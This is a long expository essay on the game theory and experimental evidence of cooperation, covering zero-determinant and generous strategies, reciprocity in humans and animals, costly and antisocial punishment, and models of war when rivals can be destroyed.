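In a population, extortioners also meet each other, and two of them soon stop cooperating and earn nothing. An unconditional cooperator among extortioners earns 0.8 from each of them, more than they earn from each other, so it can spread. Among players who always defect, it would lose 1 per round. This helps explain why *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) concludes that extortion can't be the final outcome of evolution but can help cooperation emerge.

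Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies do much better than extortionate ones. An extortioner ensures it never gets less than its partner, while a generous player ensures it never gets more. If a generous player's partner always cooperates, both receive the full reward, b − c. If the partner defects, both receive less than this, and the generous player receives less than its partner.

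Generosity has to be limited. Let χ be the partner's shortfall divided by the generous player's. In a population of N players, a generous zero-determinant strategy is "robust" if

χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1).

A strategy is robust if no newcomer is more likely to take over than one with no advantage or disadvantage would be, at least when selection is weak. In a large population, a generous player can lose up to about twice as much as its partner and still be robust. By this formula, the version of tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in four is robust in the running example if the population has at least 14 members.

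Stewart and Plotkin then simulated populations of 100 with the same payoffs, b = 3 and c = 1. Populations that started with extortion evolved towards generosity when players could use only zero-determinant strategies. In further simulations, where players could use any strategy that depends on the previous round, evolution favoured generous strategies except in very small populations. Populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance.

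In very small populations, extortioners were common and generous players were almost absent. If there are only two players, one can spread only by outscoring the other, and extortion guarantees this. This qualifies the case for having other powerful entities, since a handful of them competing for relative position might resemble the small populations more than the large ones.

### Players that learn

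A player can align a partner's interests with its own without knowing any of this theory. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) built a learning program, the "enforcer", trained only to make both players' payoffs equal. After playing 100 random strategies in succession in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a δ of 0.99, it had learned something close to tit-for-tat.

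Against a strategy like this, a selfish partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the enforcer's too, so its best option is to cooperate. A selfish partner can also learn to cooperate with a player who uses win-stay lose-shift, but this may take longer, and that player's payoff may fall in the meantime.

The method also worked in games whose payoffs change from round to round. In one, most rounds had a payoff of zero, and the enforcer faced a partner learning to maximise its own payoff. Average payoffs rose over 100 runs, but in some runs the partner failed to find the cooperative strategy even though cooperating had become its best option. McAvoy and colleagues assume that neither player has a built-in advantage, so their result doesn't show that a weak player could enforce equal payoffs against a strong one. The enforcer must also stick to its strategy while the partner learns.

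Another approach is to judge what kind of player the partner is. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces a "Bayesian Reciprocator" that values a partner's payoff in proportion to the probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. If giving lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, it gives when this probability is above 1/3. The probability starts at 1/2, so the Bayesian Reciprocator begins by cooperating, and it updates the probability after each move it sees. Unlike tit-for-tat, which treats every defection alike, it considers what the partner could have believed, so it doesn't judge a partner to be selfish merely for retaliating.

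In one set of simulations, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put Bayesian Reciprocators in populations of ten with selfish players and unconditional altruists. Every decision had different payoffs, and players chose the wrong action 2.5% of the time. Selfish players won if pairs met fewer than three times, but Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type if pairs met more often. With nine rounds, Bayesian Reciprocators remained the most common until the error rate reached about 30%.

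They also did better than tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and extortionate strategies in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, under nearly all the conditions tested. Without them, unconditional defection won unless mistakes were rare or the benefit of cooperating was large compared with the sacrifice. However, the selfish players in the first set of simulations choose whatever gives them the highest payoff in the current decision. They never cooperate to win a partner's trust and betray it later, as a capable power-seeker might.

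### How people play repeated games

Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers in which people played prisoner's dilemmas for money. The 2,415 participants made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Each person played several repeated games, usually with different partners, which gave them time to learn.

The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a game. The "basic" threshold is the lowest δ at which cooperation can be an equilibrium. The "stricter" threshold is the lowest δ at which grim does at least as well as always defecting when the partner is equally likely to play either strategy. In the donation game, the stricter threshold is 2c/(b + c), or 0.5 in the running example.

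| | Below basic threshold | Above basic threshold | Below stricter threshold | Above stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 34% | 51% | 36% | 54% |
| Seventh game | 14% | 49% | 16% | 56% |
| Fifteenth game | 17% | 53% | 20% | 63% |

People therefore respond to the prospect of future rounds much as the theory predicts, but only after some experience. Early experiments found weak effects, probably because each person played only one repeated game under each set of conditions. For payoffs equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1, the statistical model of Dal Bó and Fréchette predicts that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation from 49% to 62% in the first game, and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

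Even above the stricter threshold, more than a third of experienced players began by defecting. Cooperation was high only when conditions were very favourable, and it depended heavily on how much a cooperator stood to lose if the partner defected. The basic threshold doesn't include this loss, because it is calculated as if the partner will cooperate. Cooperation was very low in one treatment where players lost eight times as much from being exploited as they would have gained from mutual cooperation, even though cooperation could have been an equilibrium.

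People were also 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were usually about to play someone else. Two groups with the same payoffs could therefore drift towards different equilibria.

People mostly used three strategies: always defecting, grim and tit-for-tat. Very few cooperated unconditionally, and win-stay lose-shift was never common, despite its success in simulations. Most cooperation also seems to have been strategic. How much money people gave away in a separate task did not predict how much they cooperated when cooperation could be an equilibrium.

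### Reciprocity in animals

Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 that reciprocity could explain why unrelated animals help each other, but biologists have found few clear examples in decades of fieldwork. In 2003, Peter Hammerstein asked why reciprocity was so rare among social animals when the theory made it look easy. Tim Clutton-Brock argued in a 2009 review that most supposed cases had other explanations, such as an immediate benefit to the helper.

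Vampire bats are probably the best case. A bat can starve after about three nights without blood. Gerald Wilkinson reported in 1984 that well-fed bats sometimes regurgitate blood for a hungry roost-mate. Many of the bats he saw sharing were relatives, so kinship could have explained much of the sharing. Gerald Carter and Wilkinson later withheld food from 20 captive bats, one at a time, over two years. They reported in 2013 that 64% of the pairs that shared food were unrelated. How much food a bat had received from another was 8.5 times as important as relatedness in predicting how much it gave that bat. But this pattern over many months doesn't prove that a bat would stop helping a partner who stopped helping it.

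Experiments can test that more directly. Claudia Rutte and Michael Taborsky trained rats to pull a tray that delivered food only to a neighbour, and found that they pulled more often for rats that had previously helped them. In 1987, Manfred Milinski used mirrors to make a companion seem to keep up or fall behind as sticklebacks approached a predator. The fish went closer when the companion seemed to keep up, which Milinski interpreted as tit-for-tat. Critics replied that fish that just like company would do the same.

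Impatience may be one reason good examples are scarce. David Stephens, Colleen McLinn and Jeffrey Stevens had blue jays play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food. In 2002 they reported that the birds sustained cooperation only if the partner reciprocated and the food built up over several rounds before they could eat it. When the birds could eat after every round, they defected. Animals that care mostly about the next meal have a low effective δ, however often they meet.

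The dispute is partly about definitions. Carter pointed out in 2014 that reciprocity looks common if it means helping more after receiving help, but rare if it means keeping score as tit-for-tat does in a true prisoner's dilemma. Field researchers can seldom measure gains and losses well enough to know whether animals are in such a dilemma. If the stricter kind of reciprocity is rare, repeated games can explain only a small part of the cooperation that Vendrov sees in the living world, and overlapping interests between relatives and between trading partners have to explain much of the rest.

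## Punishment: when the threat of harm sustains cooperation

Vendrov's second condition requires punishment to be possible. Punishment can mean withholding help, as a tit-for-tat player does, or giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce the defector's, which is called costly punishment. Withholding help saves the punisher c, but it deters only someone who expects to meet the punisher again. Costly punishment leaves the punisher worse off, at least at first, but it can deter a defector even in a single encounter. It is also easier to direct at one person. If four people contribute to a common pot and one stops, the other three can't withhold their own contributions without hurting each other too.

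### When a threat deters

Suppose a player gains g by defecting, and a defector has a probability q of suffering a punishment that removes h. The threat deters a self-interested player if

q × h > g.

In the running example, a defector gains 1 by not helping. If a punisher can give up 1 to take 3 from the defector, defecting stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment is above one third. If the punisher could take only 1, even certain punishment would only cancel the gain.

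A smaller threat of punishment can deter a player who also stands to lose future help. With a δ of 0.2, a player who defects against grim loses an expected 0.5 in future gains, half of what it saved by defecting. Punishment then has to remove only another 0.5 on average, so about a one-in-six chance of punishment is enough.

The threat must also be believable. The victim of a one-off defection has lost 1 and would lose another 1 by punishing, with nothing to gain, so a defector who knows this has nothing to fear. In a lasting relationship, punishing can be worthwhile. If one punishment turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation, the punisher loses 1 and gains 2 in every later round, which is a net gain if δ is above 1/3. But grim can sustain cooperation at the same δ without this kind of punishment. Such punishment is therefore most useful in encounters where a selfish person would never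 carry it out.

### People punish at a loss

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether people would punish anyway. They had 112 students play a public goods game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens, and each token a player contributed gave every member of the group 0.4 tokens. In one version, players then saw what the others had given and could pay to assign them punishment points. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. Some players, called "partners", stayed in the same group throughout, while others, called "strangers", joined a new group every round.

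If the students cared only about money, the option to punish would make no difference. They knew which round would be the last, so by Axelrod's argument they would never punish or contribute. The table shows what they actually contributed, out of 20 tokens.

| | Average without punishment | Average with punishment | Last round without | Last round with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
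| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Each group played both with and without punishment. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of partners contributed everything, while in the last round without it, 53% of the same people contributed nothing. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and dropped as soon as it ended.

The punishments were harsher than deterrence required. If three members contribute all their tokens, the fourth earns 44 by giving nothing and 32 by giving everything. Three punishment points would reduce the 44 to about 31, less than the fourth member would earn by giving everything. Partners who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger, which makes the threat of punishment credible because angry people will punish even at a loss to themselves.

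### Who pays for punishment?

Among partners, punishing could also be a good investment. If a free rider switches to contributing 20 tokens, every other member gains 8 tokens a round, so a member who spent 4 tokens to assign three points could make a profit in the next round. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, argues that much of the experimental evidence comes from situations like this, in which punishers can expect a net benefit. But the other two members gain the same 8 tokens without paying anything, so each would prefer somebody else to do the punishing.

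This is the second-order free-rider problem. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, set out how it arises in a standard model. Suppose a large population contains defectors and punishers, who cooperate and pay k to remove h from each defector they meet. If x is the punishers' share of the population, they do better than defectors when

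hx > c + k(1 − x), or x > (c + k)/(h + k).

In the running example, punishers must make up more than half the population. Above that share they drive the defectors out.

If the population also includes cooperators who never punish, they do better than punishers as long as any defectors remain, because nobody punishes them and they avoid the k(1 − x) that punishers lose by punishing. Once the defectors have gone, the two kinds of cooperator do equally well, so the punishers' share can drift down. Powers and colleagues simulated a population of 500 that started with only punishers and let other types appear by mutation. Non-punishing cooperators spread towards half the population, punishment became too rare to deter defectors, and cooperation collapsed.

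*Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (Hintze and Adami, 2010) describes how punishment could lead to a cycle of cooperation and defection. In groups of five without punishment, contributing benefits a player only if the game multiplies contributions by more than 5. Suppose a defector would lose 0.8 if everyone punished. If half the players punish, the required multiplier falls to 3. But as defectors disappear, selection no longer acts on the tendency to punish. Punishers can then become rarer by chance, which raises the required multiplier again and lets defectors return.

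A private reward for punishing doesn't fully solve the problem. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that if punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, punishment can spread at first but won't get beyond a modest frequency. Once a few people are punishing, everyone else can benefit without helping.

The problem may be milder than it looks. In the running example, a cooperator always earns 1 less than a defector in the same population, but a punisher earns only 0.01 less than cooperators who don't punish if 1% of the population defects. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) argue in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that competition between groups can overcome such a small disadvantage, even in groups too large for this competition to sustain cooperation without punishment. People also don't behave as the models assume. In the experiments reported in *Dispositional free riders do not free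 ride on punishment*, people inclined to free ride punished low contributors about as much as cooperators did.

### Coordination, reputation and institutions

Punishers can reduce their losses by acting together. In a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, players signal that they are willing to punish, then punish only if enough others signal too. Each punisher loses less when more take part, and nobody takes on a hopeless fight alone. The blogger Dienekes (2010) compares this to a sheriff raising a posse. Someone who pursues criminals alone will probably fail and may be killed, while a member of a posse is one target among many.

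Reputation can expose second-order free riders, who leave punishment to others. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) models strangers who meet once, and everybody can see whether a player's reputation is good or bad. A reciprocator who has just received help passes it on to the next person, whoever that is. Otherwise, it helps players with good reputations and punishes those with bad ones. An unconditional cooperator gets a bad reputation by helping defectors when it should have punished them, so reciprocators punish it too. This protects reciprocators from second-order free riders only while there are some defectors, because without them an unconditional cooperator would never get a bad reputation.

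With b = 3, c = 1 and punishment that takes 1 from the punisher and 3 from the punished player, these rules lead to a stable population of about 79% reciprocators and 21% defectors, with an average payoff of 1.37. Without punishment, reciprocators would make up half the population and the average payoff would be 0.75. Sasaki and Uchida call punishment "productive" when it raises the average payoff. But punishment also makes cooperation harder to start, because reciprocators who punish die out if they begin at less than about 21% of the population. If they never punished, a few could spread among defectors. The model assumes that players agree on everyone's reputation and never make mistakes.

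A group can instead pay an institution to punish. In 2010, Karl Sigmund and three colleagues modelled players who pay into a punishment fund before the game begins. Anyone who hasn't paid is easy to identify, even if nobody has defected, and the fund can punish them as well as defectors. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) suggest how central punishment might have begun. In their experiment, groups tacitly left punishment to their strongest member, even when that member lost by punishing. A powerful party could therefore make it easier for weaker ones to cooperate, as long as it punished the right people.

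An institution may also have to adjust its penalties as conditions change. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) models pairs who play repeatedly while their behaviour depletes or restores a shared resource, and the state of that resource changes their payoffs. Mandal and colleagues examine how institutional rewards and punishments, separately and together, can prevent overuse even if defection is the better move when the resource is plentiful. They also find that cooperation and the resource can rise and fall in a lasting cycle.

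Under the deterrence condition, a fixed penalty could fail in such an environment. Suppose a player gains 0.5 by defecting when the resource is scarce and 2 when it is plentiful. A penalty of 3 would need only a one-in-six chance of being imposed to deter defection during scarcity, but a two-in-three chance during plenty.

### Does punishment leave people better off?

Punishment can increase cooperation without raising average payoffs, because it destroys some of the gains from cooperation. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one (δ = 0.75). Cooperating meant paying 1 unit to give the other player 2 in one version and 3 in another. Some participants could also punish, by paying 1 to make the other player lose 4. This option raised cooperation from 21.2% to 52.4%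 of decisions in the first version and from 43.0% to 59.7% in the second, but average payoffs didn't change significantly in either.

The people who punished most tended to earn least. With the smaller benefit, none of the five highest earners ever punished. After a defection, high earners usually defected in return, much like tit-for-tat, while low earners were more likely to punish, so bad luck in partners doesn't seem to explain the difference in earnings. Punishment seldom restored cooperation and sometimes provoked retaliation.

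Punishment did not promote cooperation in pairs even when one player was stronger than the other. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, matched strong players with weak ones and found that defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Adding punishment brought no further benefit and sometimes made the punished player more likely to defect and retaliate. In a pair, withholding help already affects only the defector, so punishment has less to add than it does in a group.

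Punishment may also take time to raise earnings. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton reported in 2008 that when fixed groups played a public goods game for 50 rounds, those that could punish cooperated more and earned more than those that could not. Gächter explains in Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that free riders learned there were punishers in the group, so the threat was usually enough. The threat weakened at the end, and Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports a large drop in earnings in the fiftieth round.

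Engelmann and Nikiforakis objected that this experiment restricted how people could punish. In a long experiment of their own, they let people retaliate against those who had punished them, and found no evidence that group earnings rose over time compared with groups that couldn't punish. Whether punishment raises group earnings in the long run may therefore depend on whether its targets can retaliate, as powerful ones usually can.

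The largest experiment so far suggests that both sides of this dispute were partly right. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. In the first set of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had. But it lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where a group scores 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes fully without any punishment or rewards.

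The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In follow-up experiments that repeated each condition several times, punishment reduced efficiency by 44% in one setting, from 0.72 to 0.40, and raised it by 29% in another, from 0.63 to 0.81. Whether players could chat was more than three times as important as any other feature in predicting the result. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could communicate, although Alsobay and colleagues tested at most 30 rounds. The price and severity of punishment, which theorists have studied closely, had almost no predictive value. The best statistical model predicted the results better than any of 553 forecasters, including 53 academics.

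### Punishment can enforce harmful behaviour

The benefit of cooperation, b, doesn't appear in the deterrence condition. A credible threat to remove 3 can make people give up 1 to help others, but it can equally make them give up 1 for something useless. Boyd and Richerson (1992) state the general conclusion in their title, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. In their model, "moralists" follow a rule and punish anyone who breaks it or fails to punish those who do. When almost everyone is a moralist, a person who stops obeying or punishing loses more than they save, so the rule can persist even if it makes everyone in the group worse off.

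The ability to punish makes an established behaviour harder to abandon, whether or not it is cooperative. This is a problem for Vendrov's argument, much like the one the folk theorem raises, because something else has to favour the useful rules. Competition between groups could favour them, since groups with harmful rules should do worse, but it requires many groups with different rules.

People sometimes punish others for cooperating. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the person punished. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities.

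| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment clearly deterred free riding in Boston. Players there spent an average of 2.74 tokens on punishing someone who had given at least 11 tokens less than they had. If all three other members did this, the free rider would lose about 25 tokens, but contributing nothing could save at most 12. Punishment increased contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of these. It made no significant difference in the other five.

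The cities differed most in "antisocial punishment", which is punishing people who gave as much as the punisher or more. In some, players punished high contributors as heavily as free riders. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Much of it was probably revenge, since people who had been punished in one round tended to punish cooperators more in the next. It was also more severe in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. We can't tell from data on students in 16 cities which of these caused which. Most earlier experiments had taken place in the United States and Western Europe, where antisocial punishment is rare.

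Some theorists had expected competition between groups to eliminate antisocial punishment, in which defectors punish cooperators. Powers and colleagues tested this by adding such punishment to their model. Groups formed at random, grew according to how well their members did, and then mixed again. Without punishment, cooperation evolved in groups of fewer than nine. The limit rose to 14 when only cooperators could punish and fell to seven when only defectors could. When both could punish and all types started out equally common, the limit was again nine.

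When groups stayed together longer, punishing cooperators could succeed in larger groups, because groups with enough of them had time to outgrow the others. Antisocial punishment also raised the share of a group that punishing cooperators needed to take it over, from a third against ordinary defectors to five twelfths against antisocial punishers. Coordination is not a complete defence, because antisocial punishers can coordinate as well. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allowed every possible strategy and found that coordinated punishment could emerge from individual interactions, but that antisocial and opportunistic players limited how long it lasted.

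## When a rival can be destroyed

A threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if somebody will be left to carry it out. Vendrov therefore says that punishment works best where others are easy to hurt but hard to destroy. A victim can then make a defector suffer, and the defector cannot escape retaliation by eliminating the victim.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repetition doesn't help, however likely they are to meet again, because a tit-for-tat player risks one loss to find out whether the other will cooperate, and here that loss could be fatal.

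In the donation game, killing a partner would be pointless because it would end the partner's help. Killing becomes tempting when the other party has something worth taking or is dangerous.

### When a longer future leads to war

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models two rivals who contest a prize worth Y in every round. In the simplest case, they are equally strong and each spends e on arms per round. If they settle, each gets half the prize. If either attacks, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting leaves only a fraction φ of that round's prize. The loser drops out for good, while the winner gets the whole prize in every later round and no longer needs arms.

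Settling gives each rival a total of

(Y/2 − e)/(1 − δ).

Fighting gives each, on average,

½ × (φY + δY/(1 − δ)) − e.

Fighting is therefore better if

δ/(1 − δ) > (1 − φ)Y/(2e).

McBride and Skaperdas write the same condition as δ > (1 − φ)Y / (2e + (1 − φ)Y).

Suppose the prize is 100, fighting leaves 60% of it, and each rival spends 10 on arms. The right side of the first inequality is then 2, so fighting is better when δ exceeds 2/3. At δ = 0.5, each rival gets 80 by settling and an average of 70 by fighting. At δ = 0.8, each gets 200 by settling and an average of 220 by fighting.

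Any gain from fighting comes from saving on arms. Fighting doesn't change either rival's average share of the future, since a half chance of the whole prize is worth the same as half the prize for certain. A fight destroys 40 once and saves the two rivals a combined 20 in every later round, so they are better off fighting if they expect more than two later rounds.

When a rival can be destroyed, a longer future (a higher δ) makes cooperation harder to sustain, which is the reverse of its effect in the ordinary repeated game. A player who attacks and wins has no rival in later rounds, and this advantage is worth more when there are more rounds.

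With a δ of 0.8, the rivals get 400 between them by settling and 440 on average by fighting, so no side payment could make both prefer peace. They would get 500 if both disarmed, but a rival who broke the agreement could eliminate the other and face no retaliation. In an earlier version of the paper, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) allow that if agreements to disarm could last in such a setting, they would probably exist alongside the warlike equilibrium for some values of δ. Even then, a higher δ would not clearly favour peace.

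The threshold is lower if the rivals choose how much to arm, because a longer future makes winning more valuable, so they spend more on arms. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total arms, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.39 in the example, down from 2/3.

The model assumes that rivals care only about their average payoff and regard elimination as no worse than getting nothing. With a δ of 0.8 and the original arms spending, fighting yields 20 more than settling on average but carries a one-in-two chance of elimination, so rivals would settle if they counted their own destruction as a further loss of more than 40.

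A small change to the model shows how much it helps if rivals are hard to destroy. Let π be the chance that a fight eliminates the loser, and suppose that otherwise both return to their armed peace. Fighting then brings the saving on arms only with probability π, so the condition becomes

δ/(1 − δ) > (1 − φ)Y/(2eπ).

The threshold in the example rises from 2/3 to 0.8 if half of all fights are decisive, and to about 0.95 if one in ten is. If no fights are decisive, fighting is never worthwhile, no matter how long the future is.

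### Would people take the gamble?

McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction on 72 students in Los Angeles. Pairs contested a prize of 100 points. Each player spent 30 points on arms, and a fight destroyed 30 points of the prize, so the theory predicts fighting once δ exceeds 1/3. The instructions used the neutral words "split" and "flip" for settling and fighting. Players chose once per pairing, and their choices determined what happened in all later rounds. If either player chose to fight, both had to.

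| Continuation probability (δ) | Average payoff from settling | Average payoff from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Students fought much more often when the game might continue, though raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 made little further difference. Just over half of them strictly followed the predicted pattern, choosing to fight more often when δ was 0.5 or 0.75 than when it was zero. Five of the 72 never chose to fight, and three always did.

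These figures are weaker evidence of hostility than they appear. At the two higher values of δ, fighting had the better average payoff for both players, so someone who chose it was accepting a favourable gamble for both of them. Players also had no chance to build trust, because they made only one decision with each partner.

### What if fighting does more damage?

In this model, a fight destroys the same amount however heavily armed the rivals are. Smith, Houser and colleagues (2014) object in *The Costs of Conflict* that fighting with fists is less destructive than fighting with tanks. In their alternative model, each unit of arms destroys part of the prize if the rivals fight. More arms still make peace more expensive, but they also make war more destructive. These two effects cancel, so the level of arms no longer affects whether peace is better than war.

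Smith and colleagues also assume that whatever a fight destroys is gone for good, whereas McBride and Skaperdas let the prize recover in the next round. This change may matter more. In the example above, permanent damage would lower the prize by 40 in every round to save 20 in arms, so fighting would not be worthwhile at any δ. A longer future therefore favours war only if the winner can expect to be left with something still worth having.

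To test their argument, Smith and colleagues had 108 students buy up to five units of arms each and then choose between cooperation and conflict, with a δ of 0.75. When each unit of arms would destroy 10 of a prize of 100, players chose conflict 37.5% of the time. When conflict would destroy 10 in total, however many arms they had bought, they chose it 72.4% of the time. But players in the first version bought about three units each, so a typical fight would have destroyed about 60 instead of 10. They may have fought less just because fighting would destroy more.

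Making arms three times as expensive didn't promote peace. In the version where damage depended on arms, players bought fewer arms and chose conflict 55% of the time. In the other version, the conflict rate stayed at about 70%. Cheap weapons could therefore make peace more likely if they made war destructive enough, but any war that broke out would be much worse.

### Promises that a rising power cannot keep

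McBride and Skaperdas explain war without a change in the balance of power. In Fearon's main example of a commitment problem, by contrast, a declining state fights before its rival grows stronger. It fears the settlement it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

In Fearon's model, state A makes an offer in each round, and state B accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole resource from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first round and rises to p₂ afterwards. If war costs B an amount c, measured as a fraction of one round's resource, B will fight in the first round whatever A offers when

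δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested this with a p₁ of 0.3, a p₂ of 0.7 and a c of 0.2, for which the theory predicts war if δ is above 0.5. If δ is 0.7 and B fights at once, it has a 70% chance of winning a resource worth 1 per round, so it expects 0.7/0.3 − 0.2, or about 2.13. If A instead gives B the entire resource in the first round, B gets 1, but from the second round on, A will offer only 0.24 per round, just enough to stop B from fighting. B's expected total is then 1.56, so even the most generous first offer isn't enough to prevent war. With a δ of 0.3, fighting is worth 0.8 and B should accept a first offer of about 0.73.

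Tingley ran the game with 36 students at each value of δ. Once they had experience, players in B's position rejected 63% of first offers when δ was 0.7 and 51% when it was 0.3, a difference that was only weakly significant. The difference was much clearer for offers of at least 0.7, of which players rejected 61% when δ was 0.7 and 35% when it was 0.3. In the first half of the experiment, overall rejection rates were almost the same at both values of δ, so players seem to have needed practice to see the danger of a long future.

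The theory predicts no war when δ is 0.3, but about half of first offers led to one. Players in A's position offered too little, 0.63 on average even after practice. These low offers probably caused many of the wars, and a commitment problem can't explain those.

Other kinds of repetition may have the opposite effect. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, used a two-stage bargaining game in which the rising power became stronger between stages. Repeated interaction made preventive war less likely, perhaps because a player who loses one short game can still respond in the next, whereas losing in Tingley's game was final. There were also fewer wars when the players could communicate, when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself.

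A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. Under the old European practice of "compensation", states that gained territory were expected to let others gain too, which in Fearon's interpretation gave the others less reason to attack. But a concession that strengthens the recipient can also create a commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because Finnish leaders thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

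*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. If such a system would let its owner permanently disarm everyone else, rivals could punish a broken promise only before the system was ready.

### The advantage of striking first

Even if neither side is growing stronger, peace may be hard to keep when attacking is easier than defending. In the earlier example, two equal states dispute something worth 100 and would each lose 10 by going to war. If it makes no difference who attacks first, a division is stable as long as both get at least 40. If the attacker wins 55% of the time, each state must get at least 45. If the attacker wins 65% of the time, each would need 55, or 110 in total, so no division is stable. Both would still prefer an equal division to war,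 but each would do even better by breaking the agreement and attacking first.

If the defender wins 65% of the time instead, each state expects only 25 from attacking, so any division between 25–75 and 75–25 is stable. In general, peace is possible when attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by less than the two sides' combined losses from war as a share of the prize.

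Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states can cooperate more easily when defence is cheaper than attack. He was writing about the "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. If a state can offset its neighbour's attacking forces by spending less than the neighbour did, both can be secure at once. It also helps if states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then arm for defence without alarming others.

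Fearon accepts that offensive advantages are dangerous but doubts that they often make war unavoidable. European leaders in July 1914 greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thinks such advantages more often worsen other causes of war by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would accept.

Technology that makes total victory more likely also makes total defeat more likely. Fearon points out that if states care most about survival, this can make war less attractive to both sides. Being easy to destroy therefore does not always lead to war, and is most dangerous when the side that strikes first can destroy the other at little risk to itself.

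### Fear of attack in the laboratory

People will strike first even when it earns them no money. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two players built up earnings over many rounds, and either could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost all earnings so far and most of what they could have earned later, and could no longer strike back. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite from the fear of it. They found no pure spite, but players strongly feared it in each other, and up to 80% struck. Trust could reduce hostility considerably. Simunovic also found, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, that some people will pay to attack in perceived self-defence when they would earn more by doing nothing.

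Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons to the first-strike game. In each of 12 rounds, players earned money and could spend one Australian dollar on a "rocket". For another AU$1.50, they could strike. A striker with more rockets than the other player deactivated that player without being harmed. A striker with fewer deactivated only themselves, and a striker with the same number deactivated both players. Selfish players who expected others to be selfish would never arm or strike, since arming and striking both lose money.

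Strikes became much more frequent when one player started with an extra half rocket, so that the two could never be equal. Equality favoured peace in this game, unlike in most of the statistics on war between states. This is probably because, under the rules, an attack on an equal was certain to destroy the attacker as well.

Players also struck much less often when they couldn't see how many rockets the other had, although they didn't buy significantly fewer rockets. A player who can't see the other's weapons can't be sure that an attack is safe. Secrecy may therefore protect a weak party better than openness, at least while its rival thinks it might be strong.

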